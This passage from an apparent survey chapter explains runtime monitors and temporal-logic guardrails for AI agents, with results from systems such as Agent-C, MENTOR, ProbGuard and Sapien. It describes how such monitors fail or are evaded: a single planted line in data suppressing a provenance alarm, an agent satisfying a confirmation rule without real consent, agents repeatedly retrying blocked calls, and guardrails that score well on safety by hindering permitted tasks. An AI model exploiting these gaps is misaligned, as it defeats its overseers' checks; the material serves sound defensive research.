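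### Approvals that expire

Clocks add more classes. Suppose an approval to delete a folder expires after k ticks, so that a deletion is safe if at most k ticks have passed since the latest approval. The monitor has to distinguish every age of the latest approval from 0 to k ticks, which makes k + 1 classes. Histories with no valid approval form one more, for a total of k + 2.

None of these classes can be merged. Suppose the latest approval is i ticks old in one history and older in another. After k − i more ticks, the first approval is exactly k ticks old and still valid, but the second has expired, so a deletion is safe only in the first history. The class with no valid approval differs from the rest because an immediate deletion is unsafe.

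With hourly ticks and approvals that last a day, k is 24 and there are 26 classes. If the agent works on n folders, each with its own approval, the numbers multiply to give (k + 2)ⁿ classes, because any combination of ages can occur and a difference in any one folder may matter later. For three folders, that is 26³, or 17,576. *CMSC 28000 — Lecture 11*, course notes from the University of Chicago, proves a similar result for two repeating counters. If one cycles through p values and the other through q, a machine that tracks both needs exactly pq states.

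Writing out every class as a separate state would take 17,576 states for three folders and a 142-digit number of states for a hundred. Real monitors avoid this by storing a table with one entry per object. For three folders, the table has three entries with 26 possible values each, which can represent all 17,576 combinations in 15 bits. A fourth folder adds one entry to the table, but would make the list of states 26 times as long.

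Storing the time of each approval is usually simpler than storing its age, because the monitor has nothing to update when the clock ticks. When the agent asks to delete a folder, the monitor subtracts the stored time from the current time. If the clock ticks every second, a one-day approval has 86,402 classes, but the table still holds only one time per folder. The monitor can also remove expired entries, so the table grows with the number of valid approvals rather than the length of the trace.

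Storing one time per folder is enough only because a new approval replaces the old one. Suppose each approval instead opens a one-hour slot for deletion exactly 24 hours later, to give the owner a day to reconsider. An older approval then still matters after a newer one, so the monitor has to remember whether the owner gave an approval in each of the last 24 hours. That makes 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, classes for a single folder. Malkin proves the same count for a machine that checks whether the 24th symbol from the end of a string is a 1. An engineer can still enforce the rule with little memory by storing the 24 bits instead of listing the states.

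Rules that connect several objects need entries of their own. *Agents as Software* mentions a shopping agent with a budget, whose monitor must keep a running total across purchases. In Kaptein and colleagues' design, the record for each task holds values such as the highest sensitivity of any data read, whether a person has given approval, and the number of steps so far. Each value can be updated quickly when an event arrives.

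A monitor sometimes has to remember the contents of what an agent has read, as well as flags and totals, because those contents can determine what the agent may do. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, consider the request "refund the person who sent me money last week". Nobody can name the right recipient in advance, so their system stores the list of transactions when the agent fetches it, and then allows a payment only to a sender and for an amount on that list. The system can therefore allow different payments in two runs that have reached the same step of the procedure, if their stored lists differ.

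They compared Sapien with a simple list of permitted tools for each task, which requires no memory. They assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent, and checked whether the policy left any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. On the short tasks in AgentDojo, Sapien ruled out 93.2% to 95.2% of attacks, depending on the language model, and the lists ruled out 82.7% to 86.8%. On Toolathlon, a collection of longer tasks, Sapien ruled out 64.6% with one model, and the lists ruled out 32.4%. Memory doesn't account for the whole difference, because Sapien also checks details that the lists ignore, such as a recipient named in the user's request. Agents under Sapien completed one to five fewer of the 97 AgentDojo tasks than agents with no policy, often because the policy was based on a wrong guess about how the data would look.

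## What a monitor can prevent and what it can only observe

A monitor can't prevent every violation it can recognise, however much it remembers. A clinic's log can show to the minute when a radiotherapy patient has gone too long without treatment, but by then the gap has happened. Whether a monitor can prevent a violation depends on the form of the rule and which events the monitor can block.

### Safety and liveness

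A safety property is a rule that, if broken, is broken at a definite moment and can't be repaired by anything that happens later. "No deletion after the owner revokes approval" is an example, because once the agent has deleted a folder after approval was revoked, no later event makes the run acceptable. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, as in "every run eventually includes an audit". No matter how long a run has gone without an audit, it can still satisfy this rule, because the next event could be one.

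Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, define safety and liveness properties by how a run could continue. If a run breaks a safety property, some finite beginning of it already breaks the rule, and no continuation can fix that. Under a liveness property, every finite beginning has at least one continuation that satisfies the rule.

The names "safety" and "liveness" describe the form of a rule, not how much harm a violation does. "The cooling water eventually comes on" is a liveness property, though people could die if it never did. Adding a deadline turns it into a safety property, because if the rule says "within ten minutes" and ten minutes pass without water, the violation is final.

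### What a monitor can enforce by halting

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked which rules a monitor can enforce if it reads each step just before the system takes it and can do nothing except halt the system. He argued as follows:

1. The monitor has the record of only one run, so the rule must judge each run by itself.
2. The monitor has no record of the future. If the run so far breaks the rule, the system might stop there, so the monitor has to halt it even if a later event would have put things right. The monitor can avoid halting acceptable runs only if no later event could ever do that.
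3. The monitor has to act after a finite number of events, so every unacceptable run must break the rule within a finite number of events.

Any rule that meets these conditions is a safety property. A monitor that can only halt a system therefore enforces only safety properties.

Halting a run to enforce the audit rule can prevent the audit that the rule requires. If a monitor halts the run after ten events without an audit, the eleventh event might have been the audit. Schneider gives the example of a seller who must serve a customer after taking payment. A monitor can halt a seller who takes the money and starts doing something else, but the customer still won't be served.

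### Events that a monitor cannot block

Not every safety property is enforceable either. Schneider pointed out that nobody can stop time from passing, so a halting monitor can't guarantee that a user waits no more than a certain number of seconds. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) built this limit into the theory by dividing events into two kinds. A monitor can block controllable events, such as a login, but can only record observable ones, such as a hardware failure or a clock tick.

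The two example rules use one tick per time unit. Under the login rule, nobody may log in for at least three time units after a failure.

| Event | Can the monitor block it? | Ticks since the failure | Monitor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| failure | no | 0 | starts counting |
| tick | no | 1 | counts |
| login | yes | 1 | blocks it |
| three more ticks | no | 4 | counts |
| login | yes | 4 | allows it |

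The monitor waits for four ticks because the first may come immediately after the failure, in which case three ticks would take little more than two time units.

Under the delivery rule, the system must deliver within three time units of a request.

| Event | Can the monitor block it? | Has the system broken the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| request | yes | no |
| first, second and third ticks | no | no |
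| fourth tick, with no delivery yet | no | yes |

After the third tick, the run is still acceptable because the delivery may come before the fourth. If the fourth tick comes first, the run breaks the rule, and the monitor can't block the tick. Halting the system after the third tick doesn't help, because the clock keeps running and the halted system can't make the delivery.

Both rules are safety properties, but a login breaks one and a clock tick breaks the other. Basin and colleagues generalize this difference into a test: a rule is enforceable only if every run that breaks it is beyond repair at some point other than just after an event the monitor can't block. Under the login rule, that point is the forbidden login. The delivery rule has no such point, because without the final ticks a delivery could still repair the run.

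The same test applies to other rules about order and time. A monitor can't stop an owner from revoking approval, but it doesn't need to, because only the deletion breaks the rule, and the monitor can block that. An interlock can enforce a minimum gap between doses by blocking a dose that comes too early, but it can't enforce a maximum gap, because time passing without a dose is enough to break that rule.

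Schneider notes that a monitor can enforce a waiting limit if the limit counts the system's own steps instead of seconds, since a halted system takes no steps. But this doesn't make the rule more useful, because the user still doesn't get what they were waiting for.

### Inserting and suppressing actions

Ligatti and colleagues studied monitors that can do more than halt a system. Their monitors can suppress an action the system attempts and insert one it didn't attempt.

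Suppression lets a monitor enforce some liveness properties. For the audit rule, the monitor holds back every action while the system carries on as if the actions had gone through. When the audit arrives, the monitor releases them all together, much as a database commits a transaction. The monitor doesn't make the audit happen, but if the audit never arrives, none of the actions take effect.

This works only if the run keeps reaching points where everything so far is acceptable. Suppose a program must eventually close every file it opens. With one file, the monitor can release each opening together with its closing. With many files, the program might open file 1, open file 2, close file 1, open file 3, close file 2, and so on forever. It eventually closes every file, but at least one is always open, so the monitor can never release the actions.

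Some actions can't be held back. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of an email whose reply the program needs before it can continue. A monitor can't report the email as sent and hold it until the reply arrives, because no reply will come until the email is actually sent.

A monitor that can insert actions can enforce the delivery rule. If the third tick passes without a delivery, the monitor delivers the goods itself before the fourth. It must then suppress any later delivery by the system, or the customer will get two. If a delivery takes one and a half time units, the monitor must start at least that long before the fourth tick, so it will sometimes step in when the system was about to deliver anyway.

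A monitor can prevent harm from a missing step only if it can perform that step itself. A controller can open a cooling valve when an operator forgets to. But during the Irish cyberattack, no monitor could have given patients their radiotherapy while the treatment machines were out of use.

### Rules that no single run can break

Suppose two clinics post test results in identical envelopes. The north clinic posts every letter on Tuesday, while the south clinic posts negative results on Monday and positive ones on Tuesday. A postman who collects a letter on Tuesday learns that the result is positive if it came from the south clinic, but learns nothing about the result if it came from the north clinic. Both clinics can produce the same trace, "positive result, letter posted on Tuesday".

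A monitor can't determine from this trace whether information leaked, because that depends on what the clinic would have done with a negative result. Schneider similarly notes that whether a program's output reveals a secret depends partly on its output in other possible runs. Clarkson and Schneider later gave the name "hyperproperties" to rules about whole sets of runs, including rules against leaking secrets.

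Halting can even create a leak. Suppose a third clinic tosses a coin to decide whether to post each letter on Monday or Tuesday, so the day reveals nothing about the result. If a monitor blocks positive letters on Mondays, a Monday posting date reveals that the result is negative. By contrast, blocking some runs can never make a system break a safety property it satisfied before.

In practice, monitors prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter rule that applies to each run separately. "Post only on Tuesdays" prevents this leak, but also forbids the harmless coin toss. Another of Schneider's examples, "send no messages after reading a file", likewise blocks messages that contain nothing from the file.

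### The last moment at which blocking helps

Blocking helps until no available action can avoid the harm. A monitor can block a deletion just before it happens. Nobody can block a crash or an explosion, so the monitor has to act earlier to prevent one.

For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second that can slow down by 5 metres per second every second needs 40 metres to stop. A monitor that raises the alarm when a crash is one second away does so 20 metres from the obstacle. Even if the car brakes at once, it hits the obstacle at about 14 metres per second.

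Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2026), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, give a general definition. Let ℓ(s) be the distance between state s and failure, with a negative value meaning that the system has failed. The value of a state is

V(s) = max over π of (min over t of ℓ(sₜ))

where π is a way of choosing actions and sₜ is the state it leads to at time t. V(s) is therefore the closest the system comes to failure if it acts as well as possible from now on. If V(s) is negative, failure is unavoidable.

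That point can come early. In one of their tests, a shopping agent had to get a cart of seven items under $50 before checkout and could remove only five. The table follows an agent based on Llama-3.1-8B, a small 2024 model. The last column is calculated from the prices.

| Item removed | Cart total | Removals left | Lowest total still reachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | $469.89 | 5 | $31.46 |
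| $68.50 | $401.39 | 4 | $31.46 |
| $23.95 | $377.44 | 3 | $31.46 |
| $14.47 | $362.97 | 2 | $50.99 |
| $34.00 | $328.97 | 1 | $118.98 |
| $209.99 | $118.98 | 0 | $118.98 |

The agent broke the budget at checkout, but the third removal had already made that unavoidable, by 99 cents. A monitor that checked only whether the total was falling would have found nothing wrong.

Pandya and colleagues trained a monitor called ReGuard on the eventual outcomes of actions, together with a program that chooses a safer action when the monitor raises an alarm. ReGuard kept seven of eight carts under budget, compared with five for the Llama agent. In a driving simulation, a monitor trained to flag only actions that would cause a crash at the next step hardly increased the share of successful drives, even when paired with a good recovery program, because its alarms came too late for the car to steer away.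 ReGuard wrongly flagged only 1% of the actions from which recovery was still possible, but it also flagged only 56% of those after which its own recovery failed.

### Guardrails that predict violations

Guardrails are monitors that check what an AI system is about to do. Most evaluate the current action, but since 2025 several groups have built guardrails that estimate whether the run is likely to lead to a violation and intervene before one occurs.

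*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The system reduces each moment to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. It then counts how often each combination leads to each of the others in recorded runs. From these counts it calculates the probability that the current run will stay safe, and it intervenes when that probability falls below a threshold.

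They tested it on simulated household tasks, with an agent based on GPT-4o mini.

| Response to an alarm | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| no monitor | none | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| halt | 30% | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| halt | 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| halt | 70% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| halt | 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| warn the agent | 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

When the monitor halted the agent at the 90% threshold, about 87% of runs were safe but incomplete. Warning the agent and letting it choose another action worked much better. The agent completed almost as many tasks as it did with halting at the 30% threshold, and half as many runs were unsafe.

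In driving simulations, the monitor raised no false alarms at the 30% threshold. Its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation, and the shortest of these came too late to be of use. At 70%, the earliest warning came 38.66 seconds before the violation, but the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe drive.

*SafetyDrift* applies a similar calculation to office and programming tasks. It defines a "point of no return" as a state from which the agent has more than an 85% chance of committing a violation within five steps. That probability assumes nobody intervenes, so despite the name, a monitor can still prevent the violation from there, for example by blocking the email that would leak the data.

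The monitor caught 36 of 38 violations, an average of 3.7 steps early, and flagged 4 of 34 safe runs. However, much of this accuracy may come from the type of task. Across the whole collection, violations occurred in all 100 communication runs and 80 of 100 data-handling runs, but in only 6 of the other 157. A rule that raised an alarm at the start of every communication or data-handling task, without examining any actions, would catch 97% of the violations and flag 12% of the safe runs.

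*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small neural network on the same collection. The network keeps a fixed-size summary of the run, so each check takes only about 25 milliseconds. On runs from that collection that it had not trained on, it intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe runs and raised false alarms in 3.7% of safe ones. The 3.7% could come from a single false alarm in 27 safe runs, so the true rate could be several times higher.

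The monitor did worse on other collections. On AgentDojo, it caught 76.9% of unsafe runs and flagged 29.4% of safe ones. Kekatos and colleagues got similar rates, 70.1% and 29.3%, from five handwritten approval rules, although the runs were not the same. On a third collection, ASSE-Security, the monitor acted before the first hazardous action in only 34.8% of unsafe runs.

*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to write a short forecast of the rest of the run and then judge whether the run is safe. On AgentDojo, the model cut the share of successful attacks from 16.6% to 5.4%, and the agent completed 68.0% of harmless tasks with or without it. Forecasting seems to help, since across three collections 7.2% of attacks succeeded when the model used its forecast and 12.3% when it judged without one. When the researchers gave the model a summary of what actually happened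 next, 5.2% of attacks succeeded.

Acting early was harder. 28.0% of attacks succeeded when the model could read only the first quarter of each run, and 17.5% succeeded when it could read half. Another version, trained with a different balance of rewards, cut successful attacks to 3.4%, but the agent completed only 46.4% of harmless tasks.

*SafePred* (2026) describes a guardrail in which a language model predicts the consequences of each action. In its tests on long-term risks, the share of tasks that agents completed within the safety policy rose from 22.7% to 34.0%. But when Lin and colleagues ran the guardrail on the *SafetyDrift* collection, it caught only 37.0% of unsafe runs and flagged 44.4% of safe ones.

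Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, examined whether the predictions themselves explain the gains from such guardrails. They let predictions block the actions of four models on digital office tasks and simulated household tasks. On the office tasks, all four models followed the rules better, but the agents used about six times as many tokens (units of text that a model processes). The household results were mixed. The share of tasks completed with confirmed safety rose from 20.4% to 33.0% with Gemini 3.7 Flash, but fell from 28.3% to 21.2% with GLM-5.3-Flash. In separate tests on recorded runs, the predictions were generally less reliable for later steps than for the next one.

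They then tampered with the predictions on the office tasks. With normal predictions, Qwen3.5-27B scored 85.1 out of 100 for safety and 82.4 for completing tasks. With inverted predictions, its safety score rose to 90.1 and its completion score fell to 13.7. Replacing the predictions with irrelevant text raised the safety score by 3.5 points and lowered the completion score by 10.5. A guardrail can therefore score well on safety by hindering the agent, even if its predictions are useless.

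These results are compatible with those of Xiong and colleagues, whose guardrail left the completion of harmless tasks unchanged. The content of the forecasts mattered more in *JANUS*, perhaps because Xiong and colleagues trained their model to write forecasts that improve its safety judgements, while Zhao and colleagues used general-purpose models.

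## Rules about order and time, and how they work on AI agents

Developers can write down which orders and delays are acceptable and have a program check them, instead of relying on guardrails that forecast violations by estimating how a run is likely to end. The rules need a language in which "before", "since" and "within a day" have exact meanings, such as temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli brought into computer science in 1977. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), temporal logic has become the dominant way of writing rules for verifying AI agents.

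A temporal rule is a rule about which events must or must not come before others, and within what time.

### Four operators

Temporal logic adds operators about the past to ordinary logic. At any event in a trace:

- "previously A" is true if A was true at the event immediately before.
- "once A" is true if A is true now or was true at any earlier event.
- "A since B" is true if B is true now or was true at some earlier event, and A has been true at every event after that one.
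- "once within d, A" is true if A is true now or was true at an earlier event no more than d ago.

The rule "approve before delete", for any folder x, is then

delete(x) → once approve(x)

The arrow means "if … then", and the rule has to hold at every event and for every x. Because x stands on both sides, approval for one folder doesn't permit the deletion of another. "Approved within 24 hours" is

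delete(x) → once within 24 hours, approve(x)

Both rules have the flaw that a memory without order had earlier, because "approve, revoke, delete" satisfies them. The operator "since" removes it:

delete(x) → (not revoke(x)) since approve(x)

The right-hand side is true only if the owner has approved the deletion and has not revoked the approval afterwards.

A harmless action can break a rule that uses "previously". Under "delete(x) → previously approve(x)", the approval must be the last event before the deletion, so an agent that reads a file in between breaks the rule. The result also depends on what counts as an event. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes a supervisor that stores each tool's output in the record of the call that produced it, so its operators count the call and its output as one event.

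### Updating the monitor's table

A monitor can store one yes or no for each operator and compute the new value from the old value and the new event, so it doesn't have to reread the whole trace each time. "Once A" is true now if A is true now or if "once A" was true at the previous event. "A since B" is true now if B is true now, or if A is true now and "A since B" was true at the previous event. For the 24-hour limit, the monitor stores the time of the latest approval.

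In this table, an owner approves and revokes the deletion of files in one folder, and an agent deletes files from it three times.

| Hour | Event | previously approve | once approve | no revoke since approve | approve within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | approve | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | delete | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 30 | delete | no | yes | yes | no |
| 31 | approve | no | yes | yes | yes |
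| 32 | revoke | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 33 | delete | no | yes | no | yes |

In the rows where the agent deletes something, a "no" under a rule means that the deletion breaks it. All four rules allow the deletion at hour 2. At hour 30 the approval is 30 hours old, so the deletion breaks the 24-hour rule but not "once" or "since". At hour 33 the approval is two hours old and the owner has withdrawn it, but the 24-hour rule still allows the deletion. An owner who cares about both age and withdrawal needs both conditions, which together allow only the first deletion.

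With many folders, the monitor keeps a set of entries for each. According to *Multi-Property Temporal Logic Monitoring* (2026), "previously" and "since" need a fixed amount of storage, while operators with time limits need a set of time intervals that can grow and shrink. For rules that nest one operator inside another, *On the Expressiveness and Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic* (2018) uses a table with a row for each part of the rule. The monitor fills in each entry only once, and bounded memory is enough even for complicated nestings.

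MonPoly, the log-checking program from the reordering test, accepts rules written in metric first-order temporal logic. "Metric" means the rules can include time limits, and "first-order" means they can apply to any object. *A Scalable Querying Scheme for Memory-efficient Runtime Models with History* (2020) calls MonPoly mature and notes that other researchers have used it as a reference point for their own tools.

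### Agent-C: checking a call before it runs

In December 2025, Kamath and colleagues presented Agent-C, a system that checks an agent's tool calls against such rules before the calls run. In one example, an online shop's agent must identify a customer before it looks up an order. The rule requires that an earlier identity lookup succeeded and returned the owner of that order. On one task, an agent that had no such rule but was guarded by DynaGuard, a language model that judges whether actions comply with a policy, disclosed an order's details without having identified the customer.

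Agent-C works in four steps:

1. The model proposes a tool call.
2. The system adds the call to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into logical formulas.
3. A solver, which is a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together, checks whether any continuation of the trace could satisfy every rule.
4. If one could, the call runs. If none could, the system discards the call and has the model choose again.

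In the third step, the solver rejects an action only if no later event could repair the violation. For example, if a rule requires an agent to close every file it opens, an open file doesn't break that rule while the agent can still close it. When the agent tries to finish, the system checks whether any required step is still missing, and if so, it ends the session with an error. As with other liveness properties, the system can detect a missing step but can't perform it.

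With an open-weight model, the system can make the model choose again by going back to the point where it began writing the tool's name and drawing a different continuation that obeys the rules. Commercial providers don't give that access, so the system has to send the whole prompt again. On a small model, Qwen3-8B, going back used up to 40% fewer input tokens and 54% fewer output tokens than starting over. If the model runs out of attempts, it receives an error message with possible reasons.

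Kamath and colleagues tested the system on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which a second language model plays the customer. They added 34 hostile tasks, in which the customer wants something the policy forbids, such as a refund to a different account. For each of two models from 2025, the table shows the share of runs that complied with the policy.

| Tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | GPT-5 alone | Either model with Agent-C |
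|---|---|---|---|
| 115 retail | 93.0% | 91.9% | 100% |
| 50 airline | 70.0% | 71.3% | 100% |
| 17 hostile retail | 23.5% | 70.6% | 100% |
| 17 hostile airline | 47.1% | 78.4% | 100% |
| all 199 | 77.4% | 83.7% | 100% |

Blocking calls did not reduce the number of tasks the agents completed overall. With Agent-C, Claude's success rate rose from 76.5% to 80.5% on the retail tasks and from 42.0% to 43.5% on the airline tasks. GPT-5's rose from 71.0% to 73.6% on retail and from 38.0% to 42.8% on airline. Kamath and colleagues also report overall rates, which rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. Averages calculated from the separate suites are lower, rising from about 66% to 69% for Claude and from about 61% to 64% for GPT-5, but the gains are similar. Some of the gain comes from the scoring, which counted a run as a failure if it finished the task but broke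 the policy.

The 100% figure measures compliance with the rules as written. The researchers scored each finished trace against the same policies that Agent-C had enforced call by call, so a monitor that works as designed must score 100%. The system also caused no harm in the hostile tasks, which follows from the first result because a run counted as harmful only if it also broke the policy. The task success figures are more informative, since Agent-C could have made them worse.

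An agent can also follow the rules as written without doing what the shop wants. The policy requires the customer's confirmation before certain changes, but τ-bench has no event for confirmation, so Kamath and colleagues gave the agent an extra tool that only records the customer's approval in the trace. The agent can satisfy the rule by calling this tool even if the customer hasn't agreed to anything. The system also relies on nobody else changing the shop's records between the check and the call, the gap that causes races between two actors.

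### Replaying recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues tested temporal rules on attacks that other researchers had already recorded. In AgentDojo, their five approval rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks and 29.3% of the harmless runs. The rules did about as well on STAC, a collection of 483 attacks in which a chain of ordinary-looking calls leads up to one harmful call, flagging that call in 347 of the chains (71.8%). An alarm came before the harmful call in 11.8% of the chains, compared with 52.4% in AgentDojo, and only at that call in 61.5%. STAC contains no harmless runs, so it can't be used to measure the false-alarm rate.

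Four programs each flagged exactly 347 chains: MonPoly, the formally verified version of MonPoly, an independent program called DejaVu, and the researchers' own monitor. A programming error is therefore unlikely to explain the results, good or bad.

The records are a weak test of the rules because AgentDojo's runs contain no approvals and STAC's contain almost none. The verdicts therefore depend only on the type of action, and a list of risky words would give the same ones. In one of the few STAC chains with something like an approval, the agent called a tool named "confirm_for_deletion" and then deleted the data. That call met the rule's approval requirement, so MonPoly raised no alarm.

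Recognising approvals by name caused another problem. The researchers sorted tools into types by looking for words in their names, and one of the words for an approval was "ack", short for "acknowledge". This also matched the end of "slack", so 595 calls that invited people to a Slack workspace or removed them from it counted as approvals. Each one stopped the rules from flagging anything in the rest of its run. Correcting this and a similar mistake raised detection in AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%. Other reasonable ways of sorting the tools gave detection rates between 69.0% and 79.9% and false-alarm rates between 26.0% and 43.9%.

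Rules about history worked better where the records contained some history. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, agents often list past transactions before they pay anyone. Kekatos and colleagues replaced the approval rule for payments with one that raises an alarm only if the payee has never appeared in the account data. Their replacement rule for emails raises an alarm only if the recipient's address is not in the user's directory or calendar.

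| Single rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| any payment without approval | 79.2% | 11 of 25 |
| payment to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 6 of 25 |
| any export without approval | 42.5% | 7 of 46 |
| email to an unknown address | 39.2% | 5 of 46 |

Those samples of harmless runs are small, but the pattern held when the researchers pooled runs from all the models in AgentDojo. The payee rule removed 75 false alarms in 700 harmless banking runs and added none. The gain is smaller when the other rules are also on, because they flag many of the same harmless runs. Across all four types of task, adding both refinements cut the false-alarm rate from 29.0% to 24.2% and hardly changed detection.

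### When the history is false

The payee rule depends on provenance, the record of where a piece of data came from and what it has influenced. A payee counts as known if the name or number appeared earlier in the right place. But the monitor's history consists of what the agent has read, and much of that comes from outsiders. An attacker who can plant text there can make an unknown payee look known.

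Kekatos and colleagues tried this on recorded runs that their rules had correctly flagged. A single planted line suppressed the alarm in 94% of the banking runs and 99% of the email runs. The line affected only the monitor, since the agent had already acted.

They closed this gap by accepting data only if it came back in reply to a lookup the agent had made. After that, none of the planted lines worked, and the rules flagged as many attacks and harmless runs as before. An attacker who controls the bank's lookup service or can forge a matching request could still get through. The weak and strong versions of the rule give identical results on clean records, so a test without an attacker would not have revealed that the weak version gave almost no protection against planted lines.

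### What a record would need to hold

Record-keeping only partly explains the missing approvals. Each AgentDojo run has only one user message, which states the task, so the user never has a chance to approve anything the agent proposes. STAC has several user messages per chain, but the user grants permission before the harmful step in only 3 of the 483 chains. In τ-bench, where the policy requires agents to ask first, the customer gave permission before a change in 1,039 of 1,980 recorded runs. However, τ-bench doesn't label attacks, so it can't be used to measure how many a rule would catch. A collection with τ-bench's conversations and AgentDojo's attacks would make that possible.

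Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for every recorded event. In this list, a session is one continuous interaction between a user and an AI system, with one shared record.

| Fields | What a rule can do with them |
|---|---|
| timestamp | set time limits and gaps |
| actor, tool, action | identify who did what |
| object, recipient | tie a check to one folder or one payee |
| source, trust domain | decide whether to rely on a piece of data |
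| approval number | match an approval to the action it covers |
| session number | tell old contacts from ones that appeared today |
| state before, state after | detect what an action changed |

The three collections examined include the tool and the action, and sometimes the object and recipient. None includes timestamps, approval numbers or records of the state. The software that runs the agent has all twelve pieces of information when it calls a tool, so recording them would take little extra work.

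The researchers wrote their own logs to test rules with time limits. In each case, the action stays the same and only the elapsed time changes.

| Rule | Time since the earlier event | MonPoly's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| export data only within 24 hours of consent | 12 hours | allowed |
| the same | 48 hours | violation |
| the same, after new consent | 10 hours | allowed |
| execute a command only within 8 hours of authorisation | 6 hours | allowed |
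| the same | 40 hours | violation |
| the same, after new authorisation | 4 hours | allowed |

In a simulated building, a compressor was allowed to start only if a damper had opened within the past three hours. The monitoring tool MonPoly flagged a start four hours after the damper opened. It flagged all six violations in the full building log and none of the seven permitted actions. How often real agents break rules like this is unknown.

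### Blocking and guiding

When the monitor blocks a call, the agent may try it again. In *MENTOR*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) observed agents repeating blocked calls until they failed the task, so as well as blocking calls, their system tells the agent which step would help.

Their running example is a company's manual for booking travel. An employee must check the distance before booking anything, may not fly less than 500 km, and may fly business class only for an urgent reason and when economy is full. If an agent tries to book a train from Toronto to Chicago before checking the distance, MENTOR blocks the call, quotes the manual's passage about distances, and suggests a distance check for that route. The manual also requires the agent to book something in the end. Until it does, MENTOR reminds the agent of this duty and stops it from declaring the task finished, up to a preset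 number of calls.

Agent-C's solver checks whether some continuation would satisfy the rules. MENTOR treats the rest of the run as a game in which the agent chooses the calls and the environment determines the results, such as a full flight or a failed booking. Before any task begins, the system works out which calls at each position in the game would make a violation unavoidable and which would bring an unfinished duty closer to completion. During the run, it only has to track the position and use a solver to check the details of each call, such as the class of a ticket.

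Anand and colleagues ran every task five times and counted it as a success only if all five runs succeeded. GPT-5.4 mini's score rose from 34% to 61% on airline tasks and from 21% to 40% on retail tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained less, rising from 55% to 64% on airline tasks and from 23% to 26% on retail tasks. The largest gain was on healthcare tasks, where Llama 3.1, a small model from 2024, went from 0% to 85%.

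The researchers used MENTOR's procedure to write the rules for AgentSpec, an existing language for agent rules, so comparing the two helps separate the effect of the guidance from that of the rules. On one set of office tasks, Gemma 4 scored 51% without a guard, 62% with AgentSpec and 72% with MENTOR. DynaGuard lowered its score to 28%. Each figure has a standard error of about seven points, so MENTOR's ten-point lead over AgentSpec here could be chance.

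### Combining monitors

Temporal logic suits rules about order but is clumsy for inspecting the text of a report. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, built a framework in which monitors written in different rule languages watch the same agent and any of them can block a call. In his test case, an agent repairs a computer system after an incident and then sends a report. One monitor, written in temporal logic, allowed a repair only if someone had approved it within the last six steps and the agent had saved a checkpoint within the last three. The other was an ordinary program that checked where a report was going and whether it contained a secret key.

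Ferrando ran seven scripted workflows with 28 safe requests and six unsafe ones. Each monitor alone let two unsafe requests through. The temporal monitor missed a report to a forbidden address and a report whose contents the system had wrongly labelled as harmless, while the program missed a repair with no approval and one with a stale approval. Together they stopped all six unsafe requests and blocked none of the safe ones. He designed the requests around the two monitors, so the result shows that the combination works but doesn't measure how often it would be needed.

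The test also showed several ways a correct rule can give wrong verdicts. In a version with several incidents, he removed the incident numbers from the temporal monitor's input. An approval for one incident then let the agent send a report about another. When the monitor received events from only one of the two software layers involved, the approvals never reached it, and it blocked both legitimate reports. Filtering the log can also cause errors in limits that count steps. If an engineer drops two routine diagnostic events to save work, a stale approval that is seven steps old appears to be five steps old and passes.

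If a rule forbids an agent from ever requesting a repair without approval, one recorded request of that kind breaks the rule permanently, even if the monitor blocks the repair. A monitor that blocks everything after a violation will then refuse all later requests. Ferrando's monitor instead checks each new request against what has actually taken place, so the agent can obtain the approval and try again. Resetting the monitor after each blocked attempt would work less well, because it would also erase approvals and revocations.

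### Someone has to write the rules

The most obvious objection to all these systems is that someone has to write the rules. Companies have manuals in plain English, but few people can translate them into temporal logic. Anand and colleagues cite studies in which even experts found the translation hard.

One response is to skip formal rules and let a language model apply the manual directly. This has performed poorly in tests. With three open-weight models, Kamath and colleagues measured average compliance of 73.8% under DynaGuard, compared with 82.3% under AgentSpec and 100% under Agent-C. In *VerAct*, Nguyen found that agents performed 41% worse when language models verified their own actions, mainly because the models got confused about time (62.9%) or made arithmetic mistakes (33.5%). A separate rule-checking program allowed no violations in 28,080 runs.

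A language model can still help by writing the rules once, before any agent runs. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the retail policy for Agent-C. With the translated rules, Qwen3-8B complied in every run and completed 42.1% of the tasks, the same results as with the handwritten rules. The translation contained some unnecessary checks.

MENTOR uses three language models to translate the manual into rules. The first writes the rules, and the second writes sample runs and labels each one as compliant or not. A program then compares the labels with the rules' verdicts. Where they disagree, the first model revises the rule or disputes the label, and the third model settles any remaining disagreements. Even when the labels and verdicts agree, the rules may be wrong, because the first two models may have misread the manual in the same way. When the researchers used weaker models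 for the translation, the agents' compliance dropped.

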